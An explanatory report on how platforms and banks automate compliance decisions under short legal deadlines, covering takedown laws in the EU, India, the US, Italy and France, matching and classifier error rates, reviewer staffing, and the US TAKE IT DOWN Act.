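# Automating legal compliance decisions under short statutory deadlines

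## The legal duties, their deadlines and the kinds of automation

Some laws give companies a very short, fixed time to act against something a customer has posted or ordered, such as a terrorist video, an intimate photograph published without consent, a pirated football stream or a suspicious bank transfer. Platforms and banks sometimes receive more of these cases than their staff can read in time, so they use software for some or all of the work. The software may read the complaint, find the item, decide whether the law applies to it and block it, while people check some of the results.

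Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has worked under such a deadline in India since February 2026. According to *India's Opposition Party Takes Meta's Automated Takedowns to Court* (Sinha, 2026), the rules give a platform three hours to carry out a government takedown notice, down from 36. A large platform must also run software that finds and blocks any post identical to one it has already removed under such a notice. Meta restricted 5.44 million items in India under local law in the first half of 2026, up from 41,357 in the previous six months. The new total is about 30,000 a day. Meta attributes the increase to automatic detection of identical copies, not to more orders. In late October Instagram took down reels (short videos) by LiveLaw, an Indian legal news site, covering Supreme Court proceedings. LiveLaw sued to get two of them back, and the Delhi High Court issued notice on the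 petition on 19 November (LiveLaw, 2026).

A person or an automated system at Meta had to decide whether Indian law required the company to remove those two reels. That is a compliance judgment, a firm's decision on whether the law requires it to act against a post, payment or account. It differs from enforcing house rules, where a platform deletes a post because its own terms, not a statute, forbid it. It also differs from a court's ruling, and a court may later find that the firm was wrong. A firm risks a penalty if it leaves unlawful material up, but if it takes down lawful material, which is called over-removal, most of the harm falls on the person who posted it.

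The firm must judge whether the order or complaint is genuine and complete, which item it concerns, whether that item is unlawful, and what the firm must do about it and in which countries. How many of these questions the firm has to answer itself depends mostly on what triggered the matter.

### Orders, requests and the firm's own searches

A platform that receives an official order does not have to make the hardest decision, whether the material is illegal, because the authority has already made it. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2021/784* (2021), on terrorist content online, an authority in a member state decides that a post is terrorist content and sends the platform a removal order, a binding instruction from a public authority to remove or block specified material. The order must give the exact web address and the reasons, and carry a time stamp and an electronic signature.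 The platform then has one hour to comply. It may delay only if the order contains manifest errors or too little information to act on, or if something beyond its control, such as a technical failure, makes compliance impossible. In those cases the hour starts once the authority has clarified the order or the obstacle has gone.

A platform may not delay complying with an order because it disagrees about the content. According to FRA's *Regulating online terrorist content* (2026), an interview study by the EU's fundamental rights agency, it can contest the order only after complying. The platform still has to confirm that the order is authentic, locate the post, and choose between removing it everywhere and blocking it only within the EU. It must also distinguish orders from referrals, which are tips from a police unit or from Europol, the EU's police agency, that a post may be terrorist content.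 The platform may assess a referral against its own terms and leave the post up.

A removal request, in which a private person or company asks a service to remove material as unlawful, leaves the service far more to decide. The U.S. Congress' *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) covers intimate images, including realistic fakes, published without the consent of the person shown. A valid request needs a signature, enough information to find the image, contact details, and a brief statement that the person believes in good faith that the image is not consensual. Software can check that those fields are filled in, but the image itself doesn't show whether the person consented. The platform has 48 hours to decide whether a stranger's signed statement is sufficient. According to an FTC (2026) press release, platforms have had to comply since 19 May 2026.

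In practice, orders and requests can be hard to distinguish. Under Italy's 2023 anti-piracy law, rights holders report each pirate stream, but the notice that internet providers receive carries the authority of AGCOM, the communications regulator. Providers then have 30 minutes to block the stream.

When a firm searches on its own, it has to decide everything, starting with what to look for. Under the EU's terrorist content regulation, this duty applies to platforms that a national authority has found to be "exposed" to such material, for instance because they received two or more final removal orders within a year. An exposed platform must take measures against terrorist content but chooses them itself. The Irish media regulator found TikTok, X (formerly Twitter) and Instagram to be exposed in November 2024, according to Coimisiún na Meán's *Terrorist Content Online Regulation* page. India's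 duty to block copies requires a narrower search, because an authority has already condemned the original and the firm only has to judge whether a new post is the same thing. Banks also search when they screen payments for fraud, before anyone has complained, and their deadline runs from the customer's instruction to pay.

### Deadlines in force

A response deadline is the time the law allows between a trigger, such as an order, and the required action. Vikaspedia's *The Information Technology (Intermediary Guidelines and Digital Media Ethics Code) Amendment Rules*, a page on a government information portal, lists India's current deadlines rule by rule. The new deadlines took effect on 20 February 2026, ten days after the ministry announced them, according to *India introduces mandatory labelling for AI and 3-hour takedown for illegal content* (2026) by the law firm Hogan Lovells. In the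 United States, the FTC, the federal consumer-protection agency, enforces the 48-hour rule and puts the possible civil penalty at $53,088 per violation (FTC, 2026).

Several of these laws also rely on a safe harbour, which protects a service from liability for its users' material as long as the service meets stated duties. A platform that loses this protection may have to defend itself in court over what its users wrote.

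| Law | Trigger | Response deadline | Penalty | Automation or human oversight in the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union, terrorist content regulation (2021) | Removal order from a national authority | One hour from receipt | Up to 4% of worldwide turnover for systematic or persistent failure | No duty to automate; human oversight and verification for a platform's own technical measures |
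| India, IT Rules: orders | Court order, or reasoned notice from an authorised officer | Three hours | Loss of safe harbour | Large platforms must use automated tools to block identical copies |
| India, IT Rules: intimate images | Complaint about nudity, sexual acts, impersonation or morphed images | Two hours | Loss of safe harbour | Removal by automated tools does not breach the safe harbour conditions |
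| U.S. Congress, TAKE IT DOWN Act (2025) | Valid request from the person shown, or a representative | 48 hours from receipt | Up to $53,088 per violation | The removal duties mention neither |
| Italy, Law 93 of 2023 | Report of a pirate stream through AGCOM's platform | 30 minutes | Fines of up to 2% of turnover | An automated platform passes on the reports |
| EU, Instant Payments Regulation (2024) | Customer's order for an instant transfer in euros | Ten seconds | Set by each country; for failures in sanctions checks, the maximum fine must be at least 10% of turnover | No human step within the ten seconds |
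| United States, Regulation E | Customer's notice of an error, such as an unauthorised transfer | Ten business days, or generally 45 days if the bank credits the money provisionally | Damages, tripled for some investigations in bad faith | Neither |
| EU, Digital Services Act (2022) | Notice of illegal content from anyone | No fixed hours: "timely" decisions | Up to 6% of worldwide turnover | Platforms must disclose automated decisions; qualified staff must supervise decisions on internal appeals |

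The deadlines differ more than a single column of times suggests. The ten-second limit covers the whole payment, and the regulation sets no separate period for fraud checks, so the bank must finish any check within the ten seconds or refuse the payment. American banks, by contrast, have a period for investigation, which they can extend by provisionally crediting the disputed sum. Deadlines set in hours also keep running outside business days, including nights and weekends. An order under the EU regulation may arrive on a Sunday night, and exposed platforms are expected to keep a contact point open around the clock. Some experts interviewed by FRA add that authorities sometimes collect items and send the orders in a batch, which leaves the platform one hour to handle them all.

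The Digital Services Act, the EU's general law on illegal content online, requires prompt action without setting a fixed deadline. A platform must handle notices in a timely, diligent, non-arbitrary and objective way, and to keep its safe harbour it must act "expeditiously" once it knows of illegal material. A notice counts as giving it that knowledge only if a diligent platform could recognise the illegality without a detailed legal examination. Hard cases therefore get more time than easy ones, which a fixed deadline would not allow, but neither the platform nor the person complaining can tell in advance when time will run out.

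Fixed deadlines in hours are nevertheless becoming more common. India's shorter limits and the American 48-hour limit both took effect in 2026. That February, the British government announced a plan to require platforms to remove intimate images within 48 hours of a report, with fines of up to 10% of worldwide revenue.

In most of these laws the penalties encourage removal. The American act shields a platform from claims over material it took down in good faith, on facts that made unlawful publication apparent, even if the image turns out to have been lawful. It does not similarly shield a platform that examined a request carefully and wrongly refused it. India's rules also protect firms that remove material. The European Union's terrorist content regulation does more to balance the two errors. It also provides for penalties against platforms that fail to reinstate material when they must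 or that neglect users' complaints, and under its preamble, member states should ensure that penalties do not encourage the removal of lawful material. But the 4% figure applies only to the one-hour duty. One platform expert told FRA that the threat of a fine for slowness leads smaller firms to take a "better safe than sorry" approach and enforce more on their own side.

### Matching, classifiers and language models

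Firms use three kinds of software for these judgments, often in combination.

Matching finds copies of a known item by comparing digital fingerprints, called hashes. The firm computes and stores a short string of bits for the known image or video, then computes the same kind of string for every new upload. With a cryptographic hash, changing a single pixel produces an entirely different string, so a match means the two files are identical. A perceptual hash is designed to change only slightly when the picture does, so it also catches resized or compressed copies. PDQ, a perceptual hash that Meta released in 2019, turns an image into 256 bits, and two images usually count as a match if no more than 31 bits differ. Raising that limit catches more altered copies but also flags more innocent images that look similar.

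Matching applies an earlier decision to each copy without assessing the law again, so if that decision was wrong, matching repeats the mistake for every copy. It also doesn't account for context. The same ten seconds of footage may be propaganda on one account and evidence in a news report on another, but its hash is identical in both places. The European Union expressly exempts journalistic, educational and research uses from its definition of terrorist content.

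A classifier is a model that gives an item a label, or a score for how likely it is to belong to a class. Developers train it on thousands or millions of past items that people have already labelled, and it learns which features went with each label. In a bank these may include the size of the payment, the age of the account, and whether the customer has paid this recipient before. Unlike matching, a classifier can handle material nobody has seen before. It can return a score in a fraction of a second, which is fast enough to use within a ten-second payment. But it learns from the past decisions of the people who did the labelling. If they misread a statute, or if the statute has since changed, the scores will follow the old labels until somebody retrains the model.

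A language model is a general text model that a firm can ask to apply a written rule to an item. The firm gives it the text of the provision, the post, and perhaps the complaint and the surrounding conversation, and asks for an answer with reasons. Many models accept images as well. When the law changes, the firm can rewrite the instruction instead of retraining the model. A language model can also take account of an exemption for journalism if someone supplies the context showing that the post is journalism. It costs more per item than a classifier, its answer may change with the wording of the instruction, and the reasons it gives may not be what produced the answer.

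A platform might run matching on every upload, pass the unmatched uploads to a classifier, and send only those with doubtful scores to a language model or a member of staff. To carry out an official order, it mainly needs software that authenticates the sender and finds the post. When a private complaint arrives, no official has decided whether the post is illegal, so a classifier or language model makes that judgment instead.

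### Counting the errors

In a hypothetical example, a firm examines 100 posts. A careful lawyer with no deadline would find ten of them unlawful, but the firm's software acts on twelve.

| | Software acts | Software leaves the post up | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlawful | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Lawful | 4 | 86 | 90 |
| Total | 12 | 88 | 100 |

The base rate is the share of the items examined that are unlawful, here 10%. Precision is the share of the items the system acted on that were unlawful, here 8 of 12, or 67%. Recall is the share of unlawful items that the system acted on, here 8 of 10, or 80%. The four lawful posts in the first column are the over-removals. Overall accuracy is the easiest figure for firms to advertise. It is 94% here, but a system that never removed anything would score 90%.

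Where the numbers fall depends on the threshold, the score or probability above which the system acts. If the firm lowers it until the software acts on 25 posts, including all ten unlawful ones, recall rises to 100% and precision drops to 40%, with fifteen lawful posts gone. No threshold is correct in itself. A firm that counted only its own costs would compare what each error costs it. Let *p* be the probability that a post is unlawful, *M* the cost to the firm of missing an unlawful post and *R* the cost of removing a lawful one. Leaving the post up costs *pM* on average and removing it costs (1 − *p*)*R*, so removal is cheaper whenever

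*p* > *R* / (*R* + *M*).

If *M* is the American maximum of $53,088 and *R* is, say, $50 for an annoyed customer, the firm should remove anything with more than about a 0.1% chance of being unlawful. This overstates the pressure to remove posts, because the FTC will not pursue every miss and the act penalises only a failure to comply "reasonably". If one miss in a hundred led to the full penalty, the threshold would be nearly 9%, and the firm would still remove some posts it thought were ten times more likely to be lawful than unlawful.

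The base rate does as much damage as a badly chosen threshold, and it is easier to overlook. The software in the table wrongly acts on 4 of 90 lawful posts, about 4.4%. Write *b* for the base rate, *r* for recall and *f* for that rate of false alarms, and

precision = *rb* / (*rb* + *f*(1 − *b*)).

If the same software, with the same error rates, screens 100,000 ordinary uploads of which one in a thousand is unlawful, it catches 80 of the 100 unlawful posts and removes about 4,440 lawful ones. Precision falls from 67% to under 2%. Somebody has already picked out the items named in complaints and orders, so the share of unlawful items is usually far higher among them than among uploads in general. A classifier that performs fairly well on complaints can therefore do great harm when a firm applies it to everything its users post.

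## Working out whether people can decide in time

No workforce could read everything users upload, with or without a deadline, but answering orders and complaints is a far smaller job. Critics of short deadlines often argue that platforms can meet them only by automating. *Rushing to Judgment* (Mchangama, Alkiviadou and Mendiratta, 2021), a report for the Danish think tank Justitia, lists growing reliance on algorithms among the consequences of legal pressure. It notes that Facebook found 94.7% of the hate speech it removed in the third quarter of 2020 before any user reported it, up from 52.9% two years earlier. But those figures cover posts that nobody had complained about and that Facebook removed under its own rules, in a year when the pandemic also pushed platforms towards software. Simple arithmetic gives a reasonable estimate of how many people are needed to answer orders and complaints.

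### How many reviewers a queue needs

Indian authorities referred nearly 300,000 web addresses to social media platforms for removal between March and July 2026, according to *Cybercrime crackdown* (Ranjan, 2026). If the total was 298,000 over those 153 days, that is about 1,950 a day. If a single firm received all of them and a reviewer spent ten minutes on each, the work would take about 325 hours a day. A reviewer manages perhaps six productive hours in an eight-hour shift, so the firm would need about 54 reviewers each day. *Govt sought removal of 2.44 lakh URLs in five months* (Mishra, 2026) gives a lower total of 244,000 for the same months, which would require about 44 reviewers each day.

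A large platform can easily afford 54 reviewers, who would cost about $3.2 million a year at $20 an hour. YouTube has dealt with a queue of roughly this size in Germany, where the Network Enforcement Act of 2017 (NetzDG) gave large platforms 24 hours to remove obviously illegal posts and seven days to remove other illegal ones. In the first half of 2020, complaints to YouTube under the act covered 388,824 items, or about 2,100 a day, according to Mchangama and colleagues. Facebook received 4,292 reports, or about 24 a day, which a handful of people could have read within the deadline.

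The ten minutes per case is the weakest number in the calculation. Moderators at large platforms review 600 to 800 items a day, according to a 2020 report by Paul Barrett. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues, 2026) uses that figure for its own staffing estimate. It works out to 36 to 48 seconds per item. At 36 seconds, three or four people could handle the whole Indian queue. At an hour per case, which a lawyer might want for a satirical post about a politician, it would take about 325 people. A firm can therefore meet almost any deadline, and truthfully say that people decide every case, by reducing how much review each case gets.

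Firms can also still refuse removal requests. In the first half of 2026, Google took no action on 19,402 of the 65,091 items that Indian agencies and courts asked it to remove, and found too little information to act on another 17,473, according to IANS's *Content removal requests from Indian agencies, courts to Google jump 61 pc* (2026). Some of those requests predate the three-hour limit, and others may have had no fixed deadline, so the figures don't show how Google responds when it has only three hours to decide.

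### Nights, peaks and small languages

Spread evenly over the day, 1,950 notices come to about 81 an hour. The 54 reviewers would work in three shifts of 18, with each person closing four and a half cases an hour, allowing for breaks and other interruptions. Because the deadline also runs at weekends and most people work five days a week, the firm needs about 76 employees to fill those shifts, plus cover for illness and holidays.

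Eighteen people closing 81 cases an hour have no spare time, and without spare time a queue slows down very quickly. *QUEST* (Makhijani, Shah and colleagues, 2021) describes a simulator that Facebook built to plan its review teams. In one example, reassigning a queue to reviewers in Texas raised the share of available time those reviewers spent on cases from 96.4% to 99.6%. The average time from a case entering the queue to a decision rose from 189 seconds to 1,343, about seven times as long. Cases arrive in clusters and take different lengths of time, and reviewers who are always busy can't catch up after a cluster.

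Suppose a riot or an attack multiplies the number of notices by ten for three hours. About 812 arrive each hour, and reviewers still close only 81. After 20 minutes the queue holds three hours' work, so every later notice will miss a three-hour deadline if reviewers take them in order. By the end of the peak, roughly 2,200 notices are waiting, which is 27 hours' work.

To meet every deadline, the firm has to close all 2,435 notices from the peak before the last one falls due. With a deadline of *D* hours it has 3 + *D* hours for this, so the number of reviewers on duty must be at least

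2,435 / (4.5 × (3 + *D*)).

| Response deadline | Reviewers on duty to get through the peak |
|---|---|
| One hour | about 135 |
| Three hours | about 90 |
| 24 hours | about 20 |
| 48 hours | 18, the usual shift |

A surge that requires five times the usual 18 reviewers under a three-hour limit is tolerable with the usual staff under a 48-hour limit, although they would never clear the backlog and a second surge would overwhelm them. The average volume hardly matters here, because a firm can hire for it but can't find 72 more trained people within minutes at three in the morning unless it already employs them on other work and can reassign them.

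Software helps most when a surge consists of copies, because it can match the rest after a person has judged the first one. Mchangama and colleagues recount that after the Christchurch mosque attacks of 2019, Facebook removed 1.5 million copies of the gunman's video in 24 hours, 1.2 million of them at upload. Reviewing those copies at ten minutes each would have taken 250,000 hours. Matching is much less useful when a surge consists of thousands of different posts about the same event.

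The arithmetic so far also assumes that reviewers are interchangeable, but each reads only one or two languages well. A language with 20 notices a day provides a little over three hours of work. Covering it around the clock still takes one person on each of 21 shifts a week, which is more than four full-time employees, and few firms pay for that. *Language Disparities in Moderation Workforce Allocation by Social Media Platforms*, a study of staffing data that platforms must publish under the Digital Services Act, found that millions of EU users of smaller platforms, including X, post in languages without any human oversight. The Media Leader reported from the study that X had about as many moderators for Italian as for Bulgarian, although Italian posts were 78 times as common. YouTube had more moderators per post for most of its languages than for English. The gaps at X therefore result partly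 from how the company chose to spend its money, and a short deadline reveals them rather than causing them.

### What the penalty adds

Even a firm with enough reviewers might prefer to remove posts unread if missing an unlawful one is expensive. By the earlier formula, removal is cheaper once the probability *p* that a post is unlawful exceeds *R* / (*R* + *M*), where *M* is the firm's cost of missing an unlawful post and *R* is its cost of removing a lawful one. If *M* is the American maximum penalty of $53,088 and *R* is $500, to cover a lost customer and the handling of an appeal, the threshold is about 1%. If only one breach in a hundred leads to the penalty, *M* falls to $531 and the threshold rises to about 49%, close to "more likely than not". The same enforcement rate gave 9% with the earlier *R* of $50, so the firm's estimate of *R* matters as much as the statute.

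The firm also has a third option, which this calculation leaves out: it can have a person review the post. A high penalty is by itself a reason to pay for that review. Ten minutes of a reviewer's time at $20 an hour costs $3.33. If the reviewer always got the answer right and finished in time, review would be the cheapest choice for any post with a probability of illegality between about 0.006% and 99.3%, even if the authority penalised every miss.

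Review can cost more than removing a post unread once the risk of lateness is included. Let *q* be the chance that the review finishes after the deadline, *p* the chance that the post is unlawful, and *M* the penalty for a breach. If the authority penalises every unlawful post removed late, review costs $3.33 + *qpM*. For a post with a 50% chance of being unlawful, a 1% chance of lateness makes review cost $269, compared with $250 for removing the post unread. If the authority penalises only one breach in a hundred, review costs about $6, far less than removal.

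A firm can avoid the trade-off by setting a timer to remove any post still awaiting review shortly before the deadline. People then review most posts in time, and the posts removed unread are those that arrive during a surge, at night or in a language with few reviewers.

The model assumes that the firm knows *p*, but a classifier's score may be a poor estimate of it. It also leaves out that regulators often punish patterns of failure rather than single posts, and that the cost of losing a safe harbour is hard to predict. *R* includes harm to users only if they complain or leave.

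### Ranking posts for human review

The calculations above concern posts that somebody has already reported. Tonneau and colleagues examined whether people could keep up if a platform searched for hate speech itself. From all 375 million public tweets posted over 24 hours in September 2022, collected about ten minutes after posting, they drew samples totalling 540,000 tweets. The samples covered eight languages and four countries where English is the dominant language on Twitter. Three trained native speakers labelled each tweet as hateful, offensive or neutral under Twitter's policy at the time. They agreed moderately, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.50, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance.

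Across the languages, an average of 0.29% of tweets were hateful, and 80% of those were still online five months later. Other things being equal, scams were 29 percentage points more likely than neutral tweets to have disappeared, but the difference between hateful and neutral tweets was too small to distinguish from zero. The removals include tweets that users deleted themselves, so Twitter's own enforcement was even weaker than these figures suggest.

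No classifier could have done the job alone. Tonneau and colleagues measured average precision, which summarises precision across all levels of recall and is 1 for a perfect system. The best available classifier scored 0.31 in French, 0.11 in English and 0.02 in Turkish. OpenAI's GPT-5.1, which newer language models have since overtaken, achieved high recall only with very low precision when given a definition of hate speech and no labelled examples. Many false alarms were crude insults that did not target a protected group, and others were tweets that quoted hate speech to discuss it.

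The scores were much better at ranking tweets. About half of the hateful tweets were in the 3.2% of tweets that the classifiers scored highest. On these averages, fewer than one in twenty tweets in that group was hateful, so removing them all automatically would almost always have been a mistake. But a reviewer would find hateful tweets there about 16 times as often as in a random sample.

The researchers then simulated a team working down such a list. They ranked tweets by combining the hate score with the number of likes, replies and shares in the first ten minutes. Each simulated moderator read 100 tweets an hour for eight hours, and three moderators read every tweet, so the team decided about 267 tweets a day per moderator. With the staffing X reported in 2023, the team prevented an average of 24.5% of engagement with hateful tweets across six languages. Preventing 80% in all eight languages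 required 21,665 moderator positions and cost 7.9% of Twitter's 2021 revenue. That cost is above the 6% maximum fine under the Digital Services Act and below the 10% maximum under Britain's Online Safety Act, though the difference from the 10% maximum is not statistically significant.

The comparison was more favourable for the languages that a given law mainly concerns. English alone cost 1.3% of revenue. German cost about $21 million, less than half of NetzDG's maximum fine of €50 million. Concentrating on popular tweets kept these costs down, because 11% of the hateful tweets drew 80% of the engagement and two thirds drew none. Finding 80% of all hateful tweets, popular or not, would have cost 16.6% of revenue.

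Tonneau and colleagues conclude that hate speech persists because of how platforms allocate resources, rather than technical limits. Their evidence is strong for enforcing a platform's own rules but applies less well to compliance judgments. The annotators applied Twitter's policy, and a tweet can break that policy without being illegal in Germany or Britain. The reviewers also spent just 36 seconds on each reading. Costs in the simulation rise in proportion to reading time, so having one reviewer spend ten minutes per tweet, instead of three quick readings, would raise the German cost to about $115 million, more than twice the maximum fine, and the English cost to about 7% of revenue.

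Other assumptions make the result look too favourable. The simulation counts every hateful tweet that reaches reviewers as dealt with. It also uses engagement in the first ten minutes as a proxy for later exposure, although the ranking cannot work until those ten minutes have passed. The data cover only text from a single day. The maximum fine is also a generous benchmark, since a firm weighs its costs against the fine it expects. Hateful tweets in German were no more likely to disappear than those in languages without a comparable law. The researchers suggest this may be because Germany had fined platforms for reporting and procedural failures, not for leaving posts up. A firm following the 1% threshold would have behaved very differently, at least towards posts that users had reported.

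### Why legislators want speed

Most people who will ever see a post see it early. About 4,000 people had watched the Christchurch livestream before Facebook took it down, and by then others had copies. Someone whose intimate images are circulating gains little from a careful decision next month, because each new viewer adds to the harm and may save the file. Removing the images later doesn't undo that harm, whereas a platform can restore a post it removed by mistake.

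In *Audit of takedown delays across social media reveals failure to reduce exposure*, Truong, Kim and colleagues (2025) estimated how long five platforms took, on average, to remove posts, using 2024 records of content the platforms reported removing as illegal in the EU. The average ranged from 6 days on TikTok to 286 on YouTube, with Facebook at 31. They then simulated posts spreading through a network of about 10,000 accounts, with the platform removing illegal posts after various average delays. Average delays under nine hours cut exposure by 95% or more compared with never removing anything. An average delay of one day cut it by about 60%, and beyond 46 days removal made practically no difference to how much illegal material was in circulation.

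By these figures, a time limit is worth having if it is measured in hours but nearly useless if it is measured in weeks. But a response deadline starts only when the platform receives an order or complaint. Most platforms already reported a median time of under 24 hours from notice to action in 2024, so much of the delay Truong and colleagues measured probably came before anyone had noticed the post. Cutting the limit from 24 hours to three would not shorten that part of the delay. Their simulation also assumes illegal posts are exactly as appealing as legal ones, and the records depend on what platforms chose to label illegal.

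Truong and colleagues favour immediate removal only for obvious cases. For the rest, they suggest that platforms reduce a post's visibility while someone reviews it. This would prevent much of the early exposure without a rushed decision, but it would not satisfy a law that requires removal.

Restoring a post also does not fully undo the harm of removing it. A video of a protest, or a claim about a candidate posted just before an election, may no longer matter by the time it is restored.

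### How long courts take, and the Avia law

Mchangama and colleagues compared platforms' deadlines for deciding whether something is illegal hate speech with the time national authorities take to decide. They requested data from five countries. Three had none, so they also took dates from hate speech cases that reached the European Court of Human Rights. In those cases, the first court's judgment came an average of 778 days after the speech.

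| Country | Average days to first judgment | What the figure measures |
|---|---|---|
| Denmark | 601 | From complaint to police, 2016–2019 |
| Germany | 679 | From the speech, in cases that reached the European Court |
| France | 421 | From the speech, in cases that reached the European Court |
| Austria | 1,273.5 | From the speech, in two cases that reached the European Court |
| United Kingdom | 35 | From first court hearing only, 2016–2019 |

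The comparison is meant to be indicative, and it is rough. The Austrian average comes from two cases, one of 2,059 days and the other of 488. Cases that reach Strasbourg are probably harder than most, and a criminal court that can imprison a defendant must follow procedures that a decision about a post doesn't need. The Danish figure is the most useful, because a complaint to the police resembles a complaint to a platform. But even there, a file spends most of the 601 days waiting for someone to work on it. Elapsed time is therefore a poor measure of how many hours of thought the question needs, and the staffing arithmetic depends on those hours. The comparison does establish that states give themselves time for evidence and argument that they deny to platforms.

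France's Constitutional Council raised a similar objection when it struck down the core of the Avia law, a bill against online hate named after its sponsor, Laetitia Avia. Parliament adopted the bill on 13 May 2020, and senators challenged it before it could become law, according to the Library of Congress' *France* (2020). The bill set two deadlines, and the Council rejected both in *Décision n° 2020-801 DC du 18 juin 2020* (2020).

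Under the shorter deadline, a service had one hour to remove terrorist material or sexual images of children after the administration notified it. The Council accepted that such material seriously harms public order and the rights of others. It objected that the administration alone decided what was illegal, even when this was not obvious, and that challenging a notice did not suspend it. One hour left no time to get a judge's ruling before complying, and failure to comply carried a year in prison and a fine of €250,000.

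The longer deadline gave large platforms 24 hours to remove manifestly illegal hateful or sexual content after a report from anyone. The platform had to make the legal judgment itself. The Conseil constitutionnel noted that this meant checking each post against a long list of offences, not just the one named in the report, and that some of these offences depended on context. The platform had to do this for every report, however many arrived and however unfounded they were. Each failure, including the first, could bring a fine of up to €250,000. The bill contained no clear defence, and none for a platform that received many reports at once, as in the staffing example's tenfold surge. The Conseil concluded that these provisions could only encourage platforms to remove whatever users reported, whether or not it was manifestly illegal.

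The Council's reasoning, like the threshold formula, was based on incentives. It had no removals to examine because the rules had never taken effect. It objected to these limits in combination with the penalties and the missing safeguards, and did not hold that every short deadline is unconstitutional. The following year, the EU adopted its own one-hour limit for terrorist content, but reserved the highest fines for systematic or persistent failure to comply.

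## Handling private removal requests

The American TAKE IT DOWN Act covers only nonconsensual intimate images and gives platforms two days to act, twice as long as the Avia law would have. Here too, no authority reviews the image first. The platform must find the image, decide whether to believe a sender it may never have dealt with, and remove the image and its copies before the deadline.

### Is the request complete?

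A web form can block submission until the sender has provided all the information the act requires, including the signature and the good-faith statement. The law firm Orrick's guide *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026) recommends also asking for post IDs, web addresses and user names. A platform that accepts a vague description instead will spend part of its 48 hours searching for the picture.

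The deadline runs from receipt of a "valid removal request", but the U.S. Congress did not define "valid". *TAKE IT DOWN Compliance* (2026), by the law firm ZwillGen, sets out two readings. A request may be valid as soon as it contains the required information, so the platform must remove the image whether or not it can verify the claim. Or it may be valid only if the image really is a nonconsensual intimate image, so the platform has to assess it first. Under the first reading, intake is a clerical job that software could do alone. The second requires a judgment about facts the image does not show, such as whether the person agreed to publication and later withdrew consent, or agreed to one use and not another.

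The text gives some support to both readings. The statement must include any information that would help the platform determine that consent was missing, which suggests that the platform makes that determination. But the statement need only be "brief", and the act provides no procedure for gathering evidence. The FTC's guide for businesses advises platforms to tell people that they removed the content "or if not, why". That advice would make little sense if platforms could never refuse a request.

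Some refusals are fairly safe because the duty covers only intimate images of an identifiable person, meaning someone whose face, likeness or other distinguishing feature, such as a birthmark, appears in the picture. It does not cover an ordinary portrait that its subject dislikes. It also does not cover images sent by email, because the act exempts email services. The act also exempts broadband providers and most sites that mainly publish material they have selected themselves.

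Requests to remove newsworthy images are harder to handle. Publishing an intimate image of an adult is not a crime under the act if the image concerns a matter of public interest, or if the person voluntarily exposed what it shows in a public or commercial setting. The section on removal doesn't repeat those limits, so a platform may have to grant a request to remove a newspaper's photograph of a naked protester even if the photograph was legal to publish.

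Another question is whether the removal provisions cover realistic fakes. The Congressional Research Service's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) notes that the criminal provisions treat "digital forgeries" separately from authentic images, while the removal provisions mention only "intimate visual depictions". A court could conclude that platforms don't have to remove fakes. It could also conclude that they do, because the act defines a digital forgery as a type of intimate visual depiction. The FTC treats fakes as covered, so a platform that refused a request on this ground would be taking a large risk by relying on a weak argument.

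### Who sent it, and when do the 48 hours begin?

Either the person shown or an authorised representative can sign the request, and the act does not require proof of identity or authority. ZwillGen's *Nonconsensual Intimate Imagery on Your Platform* (2025) describes the required details as a way of verifying the requester's identity, but anyone can type a name and open an email account. The FTC also expects platforms to make requests easy for people without accounts. This is sensible because many victims have never used the site where their picture appears, but it means the platform often has no history of the sender to check.

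A platform could ask senders for an identity document or a photo of themselves to compare with the image. Either would stop some impostors, but it would also make victims send another sensitive picture to the company hosting the first one. If a request is "valid" as soon as the form is complete, a platform that waits for the extra proof may miss its deadline. A confirmation email is much less burdensome, but a reply proves only that the sender controls the address.

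The platform must act "as soon as possible", so it may not routinely wait the full two days. The act has no provision for pausing the deadline while the platform asks the sender a question. If the sender left out the signature or gave no way to find the image, the platform can argue that the two days start when the corrected request arrives. That argument is much weaker if the form was complete and the platform only wanted to be surer about consent. It is safest to check the form for omissions within minutes of arrival, while there is still time to have them corrected, and to count the two days from the first submission unless a required element is plainly missing.

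The deadline applies to requests submitted through the platform's process for them. A complaint made with the ordinary "report" button may not start it. Orrick therefore advises companies that use separate teams for moderation and removal requests to tell users which channel to use. The FTC also wants platforms to number each request, so that the sender, the platform and the police can be sure they are discussing the same image.

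### Copies, and protection for removing too much

Within the same 48 hours, the platform must make "reasonable efforts" to find and remove known identical copies, which the victim doesn't have to report. Orrick notes that it is unclear what efforts count as reasonable. It is also unclear how similar a copy has to be to count as identical. A cropped version isn't identical in the ordinary sense, although a perceptual hash may well find it.

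The FTC also recommends that platforms use hashes to stop removed images from reappearing, and that they share those hashes with StopNCII.org for adults or the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children for minors, so other platforms can block the same images. This could spare victims from filing the same request repeatedly. Sharing hashes also makes a mistake at intake more harmful, because other platforms could then block a lawful image based on a request they have never seen.

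The act protects good-faith removals only if the facts make unlawful publication "apparent". ZwillGen points out that this is hard to reconcile with a purely clerical check, because a completed form may not make it apparent that the image was published unlawfully. The protection is therefore least certain when people dispute consent. In the case of the naked protester, the platform might have to remove the photograph without being protected for doing so, because publishing it was never unlawful. This gap probably matters less in practice, since platforms' terms usually let them delete a post anyway.

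The act has no counter-notice procedure that would let the person who posted an image dispute its removal and ask for it back. It also doesn't require the platform to tell them about the removal. Orrick recommends notifying both the requester and the poster of the outcome. The message to the poster should leave out the requester's name and contact details, because the poster may be harassing the requester.

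### Enforcement since May 2026

On 11 May 2026, the FTC sent letters reminding at least 15 large companies, including Meta, Alphabet, TikTok and X, of their duties. On 19 May, when enforcement began, it opened a website for complaints about platforms that fail to act, according to an FTC (2026) post. The next day it warned 12 companies that offer "nudify" tools, which turn a picture of a clothed person into a fake nude.

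In its warning letter, the FTC (2026) told each company that agency staff had reason to believe the company was breaking the act, including by giving people no way to request removal. The agency asked for a reply within 48 hours but said it had made no formal finding. Orrick's mid-June timeline and ZwillGen's early-July review record no fine or lawsuit against a platform under the 48-hour rule.

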